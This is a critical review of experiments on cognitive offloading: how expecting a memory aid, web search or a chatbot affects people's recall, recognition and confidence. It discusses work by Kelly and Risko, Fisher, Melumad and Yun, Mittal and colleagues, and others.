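Gong and Yang carried out a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. They searched for work up to June 2023 and included 35 comparisons from 22 articles published between 2011 and 2021. The comparisons covered 30,889 people aged 12 to 89. They describe the overall effect as moderate and statistically significant. They also averaged five types of comparison separately, with positive numbers meaning a stronger Google effect.

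| Type of study, as Gong and Yang label it | Average d | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Behavioural phenotype | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Cognitive self-esteem | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Psychophysiology | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

None of these averages measures how much less people recall when they expect to look something up. The 0.91 is for cognitive self-esteem, which is people's confidence in their own thinking and memory. Gong and Yang's examples of cognitive load include the 2011 experiments and research on whether having a smartphone available interferes with working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They define behavioural phenotype as a recognisable pattern of behaviour, and for this they cite the 2011 paper again and a comparison of exams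 taken on screen and on paper.

The pooled articles also include a study of problematic internet use among adolescents and one of pupils using tablets for video analysis in physics. A questionnaire might show that teenagers who spend more time online report more trouble concentrating. The internet could be the cause, or teenagers who find it hard to concentrate might be more drawn to it. An experiment in which the computer seems to save some facts and erase others avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides which facts are saved. But it tests only what people do with those facts during the session. An average of the two kinds of result estimates neither the long-term effect of internet use nor the effect of expecting to have access to information later. The average could also be well above zero if searching made people more confident without affecting their recall.

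The individual effects in the meta-analysis ranged from d = −0.85 to d = 4.38. A d of 4.38 would mean that the average person in one group scored higher than practically everyone in the other, which is hard to believe of an ordinary memory experiment. The meta-analysis also includes the 2011 paper, so it is not an independent check on that paper's findings.

Gong and Yang's main conclusion about who is most affected may be backwards. They say that North Americans are more susceptible than people elsewhere, citing a figure of −1.04, but their analysis seems to have used Asia as the baseline. If so, the negative number means that studies in North America found smaller effects than studies in Asia. They also say that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but neither device nor prior knowledge appears among the factors in their published analysis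 of why the results differed.

### Aids that are sometimes wrong

AI assistants nearly always give an answer, but sometimes it is wrong. A wrong answer may read exactly like a right one, whereas a missing file is obvious as soon as someone tries to open it. If people remember more when they distrust an aid, as the Santa Cruz result suggests, an assistant's mistakes should improve recall only in users who notice them.

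Two nurses who look up drug doses with an equally accurate assistant could end up remembering quite different things, depending on whether they catch its errors. If one nurse notices that a dose is ten times too high, she may go back to the handbook and start learning the common doses. A colleague who never catches an error doesn't have that reason to learn them, and any dose she does remember may be wrong.

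The Santa Cruz experiments do not test this prediction directly, because they varied whether people could get their own notes back, and the notes were accurate. People might doubt an assistant's answers and still make no effort to remember them, because they expect to ask again and check the answers then. An experimenter could test this by letting people practise with an assistant that makes either no mistakes or several obvious ones, promising them all access to it later, and then measuring their unaided recall.

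Experimenters also need to know whether participants expect to have the assistant at the test. Someone who uses one at work every day has had months to get used to it being available whenever she wants it. A volunteer who tries an unfamiliar chatbot in a laboratory has not, and may try to remember everything in case it becomes unavailable. If the volunteer's recall were unaffected, that would be weak evidence about the daily user.

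## Tests in which an expected memory aid is withheld

Megan Kelly and Evan Risko, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, developed a test that gives people time to trust a memory aid before the experimenters take it away. It is based on the 2011 experiment with saved and erased facts, but its results have been larger and more consistent. It measures the offloading cost, which is how much less people recall without an aid if they expected to have one, compared with people who were warned there would be none.

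### How the procedure works

Kelly and Risko (2019), in *Offloading memory*, played students four lists of 20 words, with four seconds between words, and asked them to write each word on a sheet of paper. After each list the students put the sheet in a folder, and about 14 seconds later they typed as many words as they could. For the first three lists they could open the folder and copy from the sheet, and they got nearly every word right. For the fourth list they had to keep the folder shut. The experimenters warned half of them before the list began, and the others found out only when it had finished.

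Both groups heard the words at the same speed, wrote them all down and took the same test. They differed only in what they expected while listening.

Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, moved the procedure online and let participants set their own pace by clicking for the next word when they were ready. Participants typed each word into a box, which added it to a list at the side of the screen. Once the list was complete, it disappeared. In the first three rounds it came back 15 seconds later for the test, but in the fourth it did not. Participants did not know in advance how many rounds there would be.

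| Experiment | People | Recall after a warning | Recall when expecting the list | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, first | 64 | 49% | 36% | 0.92 |
| 2019, second | 64 | 51% | 35% | 1.20 |
| 2022, first | 90 | 47% | 24% | 1.10 |
| 2022, second | 110 | 43% | 26% | 0.71 |

In the first 2022 experiment, people who expected to use their list remembered about five of the 20 words, and people who were warned that they couldn't use it remembered about nine.

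These figures come from people who use an aid when they have one. Kelly and Risko (2022) replaced 13 people in the first experiment and 16 in the second, roughly one recruit in eight, because they had reproduced fewer than 80 percent of the words with the list in front of them. Some were probably not paying attention, and others may have preferred to work from memory. Neither kind of person would lose much when the list disappeared, so the drop in recall would probably be smaller in a less selected sample. The exclusions should not have favoured one group over the other, though, because they depended on rounds that came before the warning.

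### How hard people study when they expect help

Kelly and Risko's explanation is that people put less effort into studying when they expect to have the list. Repeating words, picturing them or linking them into a story is tiring, and people tend to avoid effort that brings no reward. Memorising the words gains them little if they can read the list during the test.

The 2022 experiments recorded how long people spent on each word. Those who expected to have their list kept roughly the same pace as in the previous round. Those warned that they would not have it slowed by 0.76 seconds a word in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second, or about 15 and 11 seconds over a whole list. They then recalled three to five more words than the other group.

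Almost all of the change in study time therefore came from the people who were warned. They began to work harder while the people who expected help carried on as before, so the word "cost" is a little misleading.

After the test, the experimenters asked whether people had used any strategy to remember the final list. In the first experiment, 82 percent of people who had been warned described one, compared with 40 percent of those who expected the list. In the second, which asked a yes-or-no question first, the figures were 55 and 27 percent. Many of the strategies involved making up sentences or stories, or sorting the words into groups.

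Kelly and Risko then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups disappears after adjusting for an intervening factor. In the first experiment, the groups' recall differed by 0.97 standard deviations before adjusting for whether people reported a strategy and by 0.54 after. They estimated that reported strategy accounted for 45 percent of the difference in the first experiment and 37 percent in the second, and that the change in study time accounted for 21 and 27 percent. Each analysis considered one factor alone, so the percentages should not be added. With unusually long and short study times left in, the study-time figures become 27 and 16 percent.

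The total time people spent on the final list did not reliably explain any of the drop in recall. But everyone had to type every word, and people type at different speeds, so each person's change in pace from the previous round is a better guide to effort.

Mediation of this kind is much weaker evidence than the difference in recall itself. The experimenters randomly assigned the warning, but participants chose whether to use a strategy. Someone who was keen to do well, or who already had a good memory, might both make up stories and recall more words, even if the stories didn't help. Participants were also asked about strategies after the recall test. Someone who had just remembered twelve words could easily conclude that she must have had a method, and someone who had remembered three might prefer to say that she hadn't tried.

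Both problems would exaggerate the role of strategy. Crude measurement would probably understate it, since a yes or no is a poor record of how hard someone worked, so the true share could be well above or below 45 percent. A stronger test would control effort directly, for instance by having both groups repeat a nonsense syllable aloud while they studied so that neither could rehearse the words. If rehearsal explains the recall deficit, most of the deficit should then disappear.

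Surprise or worry may contribute as well as effort. Both can take up attention that people need for remembering when they discover that their list is missing. Kelly and Risko, who describe their procedure as a "lost-phone scenario", cite work by Wessel and colleagues in which an unexpected sound made people less accurate on a short-term memory task. People who had been warned faced the test calmly, so part of the difference between the groups could arise at the test rather than during study.

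*Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) outlines a further experiment that also suggests effort is only part of the explanation. Participants expected to see the beginnings of the words as hints during the test. They seem to have studied about as hard as people who expected no help, yet they recalled less when the hints did not appear. Surprise may have impaired their recall, or they may have studied in a way that suited the hints.

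### Forgetting on instruction

The 2011 experimenters had already compared their result with directed forgetting, and Kelly and Risko used that comparison to make a prediction. In the most relevant kind of directed forgetting experiment, an instruction to remember or forget follows each word. People later recall the "forget" words less well. A leading explanation is that they hold each word in mind until the instruction comes, then continue rehearsing it only if told to remember it. Some researchers think that people also actively suppress the "forget" words.

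People usually remember the first few words of a list well because they have had the most chance to rehearse them, and the last few because those are still fresh. According to Kelly and Risko, Lee (2013) found that telling people to forget a list removed the advantage for early words but not for late ones, at least when people had processed the words superficially. If promising people that they can use the list during the test works like permission to forget, it should have the same effect.

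In Kelly and Risko's 2019 experiments, students who expected to have their sheets during the test recalled 42 percent of the opening words in one experiment and 34 percent in the other. Students warned that they would not have the sheets recalled 77 and 73 percent. The students who expected their sheets did no worse on words at the end of the list. When Kelly and Risko combined the two experiments, these students recalled 68 percent of the final two words, compared with 54 percent for the warned students.

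That pattern suggests that surprise had only a minor influence, since a shock that disrupted remembering in general should also have affected the end of the list. Later experiments from the same laboratory gave less clear results. The early words again suffered most, but the middle of the list suffered nearly as much and the advantage for the final words disappeared.

In directed forgetting, the instruction to forget comes after a person has read the word, whereas Kelly and Risko's participants knew before the list began whether they would need to memorise it, so they could choose not to try. The comparison is still useful for judging how worrying their poorer recall is. In a directed forgetting experiment, the same person forgets one word and remembers the next a few seconds later, depending on the instruction, and nobody takes the forgetting as a sign that her memory is failing.

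### Recognising words from a missing list

The drop in memory is much smaller when people only have to recognise the words. Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments in which people saved lists of 25 or 30 words, then saw those words mixed with an equal number of new ones and decided which they had seen before. After three rounds with the list available, each person did two rounds without it, one after a warning and one after being falsely told the list would be available.

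| Experiment | People | Old words recognised: warned | Old words recognised: expecting the list | New words wrongly accepted: warned | New words wrongly accepted: expecting the list | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 85% | 82% | 8% | 9% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 55 | 86% | 82% | 14% | 14% | 0.28 |
| 3a | 90 | 85% | 83% | 11% | 12% | 0.15 |
| 3b | 121 | 86% | 83% | 13% | 15% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 118 | 81% | 75% | 15% | 16% | 0.40 |

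The d in the last column is for people's ability to tell old words from new ones, which reflects both kinds of error. It averaged 0.28 over the five experiments, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.38. These values are not strictly comparable with those for recall, because each person supplied both of the scores being compared and the researchers divided the difference by how much it varied from person to person. But the percentages show a similar pattern. Expecting the list lowered recognition of old words by two to six percentage points, while in the 2022 experiments it lowered recall by 17 to 23.

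A recognition test shows participants the word, so a faint memory may be enough. In three of the experiments, participants also reported whether they remembered seeing the word or merely felt that they knew it. In the two larger ones, expecting the list reduced "remember" responses and had no clear effect on "know" responses. This would make sense if expecting the list mainly discouraged effortful study, but the difference between the two effects was too small to establish that they differed.

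In the last experiment, people set their own pace and spent 3.0 seconds on each word when they expected the list and 3.3 after a warning. So they still adjusted their effort, though it made less difference to the result. Kelly and colleagues also report that people who expected the list were more willing to call a word old, but by the formula they give, their figures mean that these people were slightly more cautious. Caution alone would make them accept fewer old words, so the drop from 81 to 75 percent somewhat overstates how much memory they lost.

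The effect may also have been small because people barely used their lists. In the first experiment, they recognised only about 85 percent of the old words even with the list in front of them. For the round in which they had expected to have the list, 72 percent said they had planned to rely mostly or entirely on their own memory. In an earlier experiment with a recall test, 77 percent had planned to rely mostly or entirely on the list. Checking 60 words against a list is tedious, and most people can do fairly well without it.

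In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) found that recognition was much worse in people who had actually relied on their lists than in people who knew they would have to do without them. They ran two experiments with 40 students each, one over Zoom and one in a laboratory. The students typed two lists of 20 unrelated words and used them in recall tests, scoring almost perfectly. They then typed a list of 48 words, and only half of them knew that they would have to manage without it. Everyone counted backwards in threes for 30 seconds, spent two and a half minutes recalling the words, and then took a recognition test.

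In both experiments, students who had expected the list recognised 68 percent of the old words and wrongly accepted about 20 percent of the new ones. Students who had been warned recognised 85 or 86 percent and wrongly accepted about 10 percent. For recognition, the effect size (d) was 1.60 in one experiment and 1.88 in the other. For recall, it was 2.28 and 2.44.

The recall test may have widened the gap in recognition. Students with a warning had just retrieved and typed many more of the words, and retrieving a word makes it easier to recognise afterwards, but this is unlikely to account for a d of more than 1.5. Surprise is also an unlikely explanation, because the students had two and a half minutes to get over it. Counting backwards should also have prevented last-minute rehearsal, which was possible during the 15 idle seconds in Kelly and Risko's online version.

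How much recognition suffers when an expected list is withheld therefore seems to depend on what people were preparing for. People who expect an easy recognition test rely mostly on their own memory and lose little without the list, whereas those who expect to copy out the list may hardly study it and then do worse even on recognition.

This complicates the use of multiple-choice tests in research on memory aids. Because the correct answer is among the options, two groups may differ only slightly in their scores even when one would do far worse if asked to produce the answer. Finding no difference therefore does not show that an aid leaves recall unaffected. But a large difference suggests that one group formed much weaker memories of the material and did not merely have trouble retrieving it.

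Magen and Tomer-Offen also examined whether people remember how saved information is organised. Their long list contained six words from each of eight categories. When students had expected to have the list, they recalled words from fewer categories and were less likely to recall words from the same category together. Earlier experiments by Lu, Kelly and Risko had suggested that memory for the general theme survives when people rely on a list, but those experiments used short lists with a single theme or category, which is easy to notice.

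Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that if people stop attending to the information they save, their memory for where they saved it could fade too, weakening the directory that transactive memory depends on. However, they tested categories of words, not file locations.

### Using an aid while preparing for a test

In Kelly and Risko's procedure, people who know they will have to remember the words also know they will lose the aid. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, separated these two expectations. In each of three experiments, 172 students copied arrangements of pictures on a tablet. They could not see the original and the copy at the same time, so they could either memorise several pictures before switching to the copy or look back repeatedly and rely on the screen. After 20 arrangements and two other short tests, the students had to rebuild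 every arrangement from memory.

In the first experiment, none of the students knew about the final test. Half of them had to wait two seconds every time they looked back at the original, and they looked an average of 2.3 times per arrangement, compared with 3.6 for the others. They worked more slowly but later put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the others. In the second experiment, which used eight pictures, the researchers told half of the students about the final test. Those students looked back less often and correctly placed about one more picture than the rest.

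In the third experiment, half of the students could copy as they liked, while the others had to look back at the original before placing each picture, so they could not choose to look back less often. Half of each group knew about the final test. The table shows the average number of pictures, out of 12, that students later put in the right place.

| How students copied | Did not know about the test | Knew about the test |
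|---|---|---|
| As they liked | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| One picture at a time | 1.84 | 4.18 |

Students who copied an arrangement one picture at a time remembered it very poorly when they had no reason to memorize it. Students who knew they would be tested did more than twice as well, although they looked back just as often. Grinschgl and colleagues conclude that these students almost completely made up for the harm to memory.

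On average, among students who knew about the test, those forced to copy one picture at a time still placed one picture fewer than those who could choose. Knowing about the test reduced the gap from 2.85 pictures to 1.00, or by about two-thirds. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the published figures are also compatible with a true gap of about two pictures. On an easier measure, which counted correct pictures regardless of where students put them, those forced to copy one at a time still scored reliably lower.

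Trying to learn while using the aid also slowed students down. Those who had to copy one picture at a time spent about 45 seconds on each arrangement if they knew about the test and 35 if they didn't. The extra ten seconds used up most of the time they would have saved by copying without trying to learn. People can use an aid heavily and still remember much of the material, but apparently they have to intend to, and the aid then saves them less time.

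Among students who chose how often to look back, looking more was strongly associated with remembering less. In the third experiment, the correlation between the number of looks and the number of pictures chosen correctly was −0.80 for those who didn't know about the test. This correlation alone could mean that frequent looking weakens memory or that people with weaker memories need to look more often. The forced condition shows that the first explanation is at least partly right, because the experimenters decided how often those students looked.

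### What people gain by saving

A test that covers only the saved material can make offloading look worse than it is. In the file-saving experiments mentioned earlier, from Storm and Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), saving one file helped students remember the next. The first experiment involved 20 students, who had 20 seconds to study each file of ten nouns, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

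Saving the first file did not help students remember the second when the first was too short to interfere with it. This suggests that students who hadn't saved the first file were trying to remember its words while they learned new ones, and that saving it meant they didn't have to. A later study, *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items are saved*, found a similar benefit within a single list: people remembered more of the unsaved words when they had saved the others. The benefit was the same whether they saved words by clicking a button or by writing them out by hand, so it is not specific to computers.

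Part of the lower recall for saved information may therefore be a trade-off for remembering something else better. Kelly and Risko's participants had nothing else to learn while they studied their final list, so the experiments measured the lower recall but gave participants no chance to benefit.

In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) examined how much aids help while people have them, so their results do not show how much recall drops on average when an expected aid is withheld. The benefit was greater in experiments that required people to use the aid than in those that let them choose. Aids also made people's scores more alike, particularly when the task was to remember to do something later.

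That second finding suggests that when nearly everyone does well with a list, their scores show little about who has a good memory or who would do badly without the list. The researchers' averages also cannot be compared with the d of 0.7 to 1.2 in Kelly and Risko's recall experiments, because the two sets of figures measure different things.

### Why the cost is not a loss of ability

In Kelly and Risko's experiments, all participants relied on a list in each of the first three rounds. Half then learned that the next list would not be available, and within a minute or two they recalled far more than those who had not been told. Relying on the earlier lists had not stopped them from memorising words when they had a reason to. The groups differed because of how hard they decided to study that one list, and perhaps also because the test surprised those who expected to have it.

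If relying on a list for three rounds had weakened people's memories, it would have weakened both groups equally and left that difference unchanged. To detect such a decline, the experimenters would have needed to compare the warned group's recall on the last list with that of a third group that studied all four lists without any aid. Even that comparison would cover less than an hour of relying on an aid.

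Like the 2011 experiments, these tests could not detect any lasting effect of years of using phones and search engines, because random assignment should have spread heavy and light users about evenly across the two groups.

A real decline in the ability to memorise might even shrink the difference in recall between people who are warned that the aid will be withheld and people who aren't. That difference is large when people can respond to a warning by memorising more. Someone who had lost that ability through years of relying on aids might recall five words out of 20 with or without a warning, so the difference for her would be zero.

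## Looking facts up with a search engine or a chatbot

In the word-list tests, people lost a list that they had read and written out in full, so everyone had seen all the words. When people look something up, what they read varies. One person reads two lines of the first result, another reads three whole pages, and a third asks a chatbot and gets a paragraph that neither of the others saw. If they later remember different amounts, the cause could be what they read, how long they spent, how hard they worked or whether they expected to find the information again. Experiments with real searches are closer to everyday life than experiments in which people type trivia, but they rarely hold all four factors constant.

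### Finding a text and being given one

*Information without knowledge*, a 2021 paper by Matthew Fisher, Adam Smiley and Tito Grillo, reports five experiments in which people studied for a quiz. Some searched for the material online, and the rest received the same information without searching. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were just as confident that they had learned the material.

According to KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence*, the researchers confirmed that the searchers had found the right material. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo concluded that once people see how to get information reliably through Google, they become "less likely to store that information in their own memory". Sparrow gave the same explanation for saved trivia, and they applied it to a real search engine.

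That explanation is plausible, but the basic comparison can't establish it. Suppose two nurses have to learn about a new drug, and one gets a leaflet while the other has to find the same leaflet online. The second nurse learns how to find it again, which might make her less inclined to memorise it. But she also has to think of search terms, skim the results and decide which link to trust. That takes time and attention that the first nurse can spend on the leaflet, so the second may read it less carefully. To help separate these two effects, a third group could watch a recording of someone else's search and then read the text. They would know how to find it again without having done the searching themselves.

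Everyone was studying for a quiz, which also matters. In the word-list tests, people who knew they would not have the list worked harder and remembered more. If Fisher's searchers knew they would have to answer from memory, they had little reason to count on Google and may have done so out of habit. If they thought they might be able to search again, counting on it was reasonable.

The result may also not depend on the internet, because the comparison was between searching and receiving a text. Someone who had to find the right shelf, book and page in a library might remember less than someone who received a photocopy.

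### Chatbot summaries and web pages

Melumad and Yun (2025) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They argue that people who learn from summaries by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, risk gaining shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even when the core facts are the same, because searchers have to find and combine sources themselves. They ran seven experiments, online and in the laboratory, with a total of 10,462 people.

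*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group used Google to learn about the subject and the other used ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice.

People who use Google and ChatGPT freely will see different facts, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, held the facts constant. Each person could type only one query and got the same facts whatever they typed. These appeared either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. A third experiment changed the topic to how to lead a healthier life and kept the platform constant by comparing ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the links.

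People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more like that of others in their group. The differences persisted when the summaries came with live web links.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing where it had come from. They rated advice written after using a chatbot as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice written after a web search, and were less willing to follow it.

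The experiments asked people to write advice, which doesn't directly test recall. Someone advising a friend may leave out things she remembers because she is bored or because they aren't relevant to the friend, and she may include things she knew before the experiment. Participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so a group that felt less involved had little reason to write down everything it remembered. The results are good evidence that summaries lead people to write thinner advice, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from motivation.

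The groups differed in time and effort. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) describes the appeal of chatbots as "Ask a question, get a polished synthesis and move on". Chatbots lead people to move on sooner, so the difference in time is part of their effect rather than just a flaw in the comparison. But if one person spends three minutes on a summary and another spends ten on web pages, the second may know more only because of the extra seven minutes. An experimenter could test this by having both groups study for ten minutes, or by letting the chatbot users spend the time they saved on another topic and testing everyone on both topics.

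Exposure is hard to equalise. The second experiment gave both groups the same facts, but the web group had to choose which links to open, while the summary group saw everything on one screen, so the web group may have read more detail on fewer points. Expectations probably differed less, since both groups used an online source and were about to write advice.

In ordinary use, the gap in exposure is likely to be wider. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. If an experimenter tests chatbot users on material that only the web searchers saw, their lower scores will look like poor memory when the cause is lack of exposure.

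Fisher's result and Melumad and Yun's may be compatible, because searching involves more than one kind of work. In Fisher's experiments, both groups ended up with the same text, and searching for it was an extra step. In Melumad and Yun's, the people with web links had to compare several pages and combine them into something usable, while the others got a summary that had already done this. Comparing sources might help people learn even if finding them does not. Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Easy Come, Easy Go?* that learning through search works best when it makes people actively encode the information, and that a chatbot's instant answers trade some of that depth for efficiency. This explanation is tentative, since Fisher gave people a quiz and Melumad and Yun had them write advice.

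### Eight days of learning about nutrition

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports a longer experiment that did include a test of knowledge. The researchers recruited 80 people online and randomly assigned half to ChatGPT and half to Google. Each morning for eight days, participants got a prompt to learn about a nutrition or meal-planning topic, such as how to read a food label, and spent at least ten minutes on it with their assigned tool. They then wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. The Google users added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview.

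At the end, everyone took a test worth up to 17 points. It included multiple-choice questions about facts, harder questions that required people to apply what they had learned, and a three-day breakfast plan to write themselves. The ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 points and the Google users 12.86.

That is a d of about 0.55, but it could easily be due to chance because only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069, which appears to come from a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would give about 0.14. The results are compatible with anything from a Google advantage of nearly three points to a slight ChatGPT advantage.

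The loss of participants is also a problem. Some dropped out because they disliked writing diaries or uploading screenshots, and the researchers removed others whose entries were consistently poor. Random assignment made the original groups of 40 comparable, but it can't guarantee that the remaining 14 and 21 were. If frustration with ChatGPT drove out the less patient users, those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, and the comparison would understate any harm. But the losses could just as easily have made the comparison overstate it.

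The most interesting results come from two of the nine multiple-choice questions. One showed the label of a flavoured yogurt and asked what it implied about added sugar. Before the study, 64 percent of the ChatGPT users and 62 percent of the Google users answered correctly. Afterwards, the figures were 57 and 95 percent. The other question compared animal and plant protein, and 21 percent of the ChatGPT users and 57 percent of the Google users got it right. When nine questions are tested separately, one may well show a difference by chance, and the protein result (p = 0.04) would not remain significant after correcting for this. The label result is somewhat stronger (p = 0.01).

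ChatGPT users probably had less chance to learn what the two questions tested, so neither difference looks much like forgetting. They complained in their diaries that they had not seen any real nutrition labels, and a few went to find some in the pantry or on Google. One remarked that ChatGPT assumed everyone ate meat. On the other seven multiple-choice questions, including those that only required remembering facts, the groups did not reliably differ.

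Excluding the first day, ChatGPT users made 98 diary entries and Google users made 140.

| What people described doing | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by how credible it seemed | 0% | 31% |
| Checking information against another source | 3% | 19% |
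| Following up with further questions or links of their own | 37% | 28% |
| Picking out facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Picking out a ready-made plan or list | 47% | 6% |

One ChatGPT user asked how much of each macronutrient (protein, fat and carbohydrate) a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT produced a meal plan and then offered a grocery list. A Google user who asked a similar question read on a dietitian's blog that carbohydrates should supply 45 to 65 percent of a person's calories. Both users had enough information to prepare a meal, but only the Google user had read the figure that might appear on a test.

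Some of the diary evidence reflects better on ChatGPT. Its users followed up on what they had found somewhat more often than Google users did, and they ended their sessions satisfied about as often, in 88 percent of entries compared with 89 percent for Google. One ChatGPT user felt they were getting a free nutrition coach. Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the diary counts as measurements, and they do not claim that the differences in searching caused the differences in scores.

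The groups differed greatly in what they read. Both had a daily minimum of ten minutes, though anyone could spend longer. Their effort is harder to compare, because the ChatGPT users did less choosing and checking, but some of them struggled to get the chatbot to answer their question. Their expectations may also have differed. The person who received the meal plan and grocery list intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study, and so had less reason to learn how to make one.

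The diaries may also have changed what people learned. The researchers asked participants to write for at least 20 minutes a day and gave them a template that prompted them to list useful things they had learned. Recalling and writing down new facts every day is a good way to remember them, and few people do it after asking ChatGPT a question. Ordinary users of chatbots or Google might therefore remember less than the participants did. The study had only one test at the end, so experiments that retest people some time after they study with ChatGPT are better evidence about forgetting.

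### Mistaking access for knowledge

Fisher's searchers learned less than the readers but were no less confident. Fisher had already found something similar with Yale colleagues Goddu and Keil. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) describes nine experiments on whether people who search the internet mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

The British Psychological Society describes a version with 202 people in which one group used the internet to answer questions such as why golf balls have dimples, and the other answered without it. Both groups then rated how well they could answer, without going online, unrelated questions such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although what they had looked up could not have helped them with the new questions.

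The people who had not searched might have lost confidence after failing to explain golf balls. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a single hard general knowledge test led people to lower their estimates of their knowledge, intelligence and memory. Comparing people who look up answers with people who struggle without them could therefore show a gap in confidence even if searching does nothing to raise it.

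Fisher's follow-up experiments address part of this objection. According to WVTF's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), the groups gave similar ratings before the task and different ones after it, so the searchers were not more confident to begin with. Fisher also tried to make sure that both groups saw exactly the same information. This control is more useful because people who are given an explanation are not rating themselves right after failing to think of one. The searchers still rated themselves higher. The remaining difference was the act of searching and any impression it gave people of how easily they could find things out.

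Adrian Ward, Wegner's former student, published further experiments in 2021. People answered general knowledge questions with or without Google and then rated their memory and thinking. In one experiment, some of the people without Google received false feedback about how well they had done. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, the people who had used Google were as confident in their memory as those who believed the feedback. People who had neither Google nor feedback were about as confident as those who disbelieved the feedback.

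Ward took this to mean that people who look up an answer treat it as their own success. The comparison is suggestive, but researchers can't randomly assign people to believe flattering feedback, and those who believed it may have had a higher opinion of their memory from the start.

In another of Ward's experiments, some people wrote down their own answers before consulting Google, while others went straight to Google. Those who wrote answers first were less confident afterward and predicted that they would know less on a future test. Both groups used Google, so having the answers cannot explain the difference. Trying to write an answer first forces people to notice when they don't know it, whereas people who search immediately may never find out. Trying to answer a question before searching also seems to help people remember what they find.

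It is less clear that chatbots have this effect on confidence. In *Mind or Machine?*, described earlier, looking things up through a digital agent did not raise people's opinion of their own minds. If web search inflates confidence and chatbots do not, Melumad and Yun's web searchers may have been overestimating when they said they had learned more new things than the chatbot users did. This would not affect the blind ratings of the advice, because the readers were judging someone else's work.

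### Asking people about their memory

A survey asking people whether AI has worsened their memory would be cheap, but it could easily give the wrong answer. If Fisher's 2021 experiments had surveyed people instead of quizzing them, the searchers and the readers would have seemed to learn equally well.

People could misjudge their memory in either direction. A nurse who looks up doses all day and always has the right one within seconds may think her memory is excellent, even if it has been declining for years. Fisher points out that people can be unpleasantly surprised during a power cut or a flight without Wi-Fi, when they discover that the knowledge was not theirs. But a nurse whose phone dies may also wrongly conclude that her memory is failing, when she never learned the doses. The hard general knowledge test similarly lowered people's opinion of their memory, though one quiz would not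 have damaged it.

In *Internet Learning*, an article about Fisher's research, Warren (2019) advises people not to overestimate what they have learned online and to check in with themselves. This is sensible if it means closing the laptop and trying to explain the subject aloud, but people who only ask themselves how well they understand it are relying on the judgement that the search may have distorted.

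Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test. An experimenter could ask the nurse how many of 20 common doses she expects to recall, then have her write them down. If she predicts 15 and recalls nine, she has overestimated herself by six, which might matter a good deal on a ward. But this doesn't show whether she could have recalled 15 before she had a phone, and her own impression of how good her memory used to be can't establish that either.

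## Repeated use of reminders, satellite navigation and the internet

Testing a nurse once without her phone can't show whether years of carrying it have left her less able to manage without it. The best experiments on repeated use of an aid cover only minutes of using reminders. Studies of satellite navigation and the internet cover years, but participants chose how much to use the technology, which makes it much harder to tell cause from effect.

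### Reminders for future tasks

Prospective memory is memory for what a person intends to do later. For example, a nurse who plans to give a patient an antibiotic at four o'clock has to notice the time while she is busy with something else. If she sets an alarm, she doesn't need to keep checking the time.

Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested whether people who rely on reminders do worse once the reminders stop. Their 2026 paper, *Offloading Reduces Prospective Memory Learning*, covers two online experiments with 130 and 280 students, according to *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026). Fellers's doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* (2024), gives detailed results for experiments with the same design and numbers of students.

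In the smaller experiment, students sorted words as quickly as they could, for example by pressing a key to show whether baseball is a sport. They were told to press the space bar instead for two kinds of target: words with a double letter, such as "ballot", and words with three syllables, such as "elephant". The first phase contained 160 words, including five targets of each kind. In the reminder condition, one kind of target appeared in bold with the relevant letters underlined, and students had to spot the other kind unaided. The second phase contained 320 words, again with five targets of each kind but none in bold. The experimenters repeated both rules before this phase and told students there would be no reminders.

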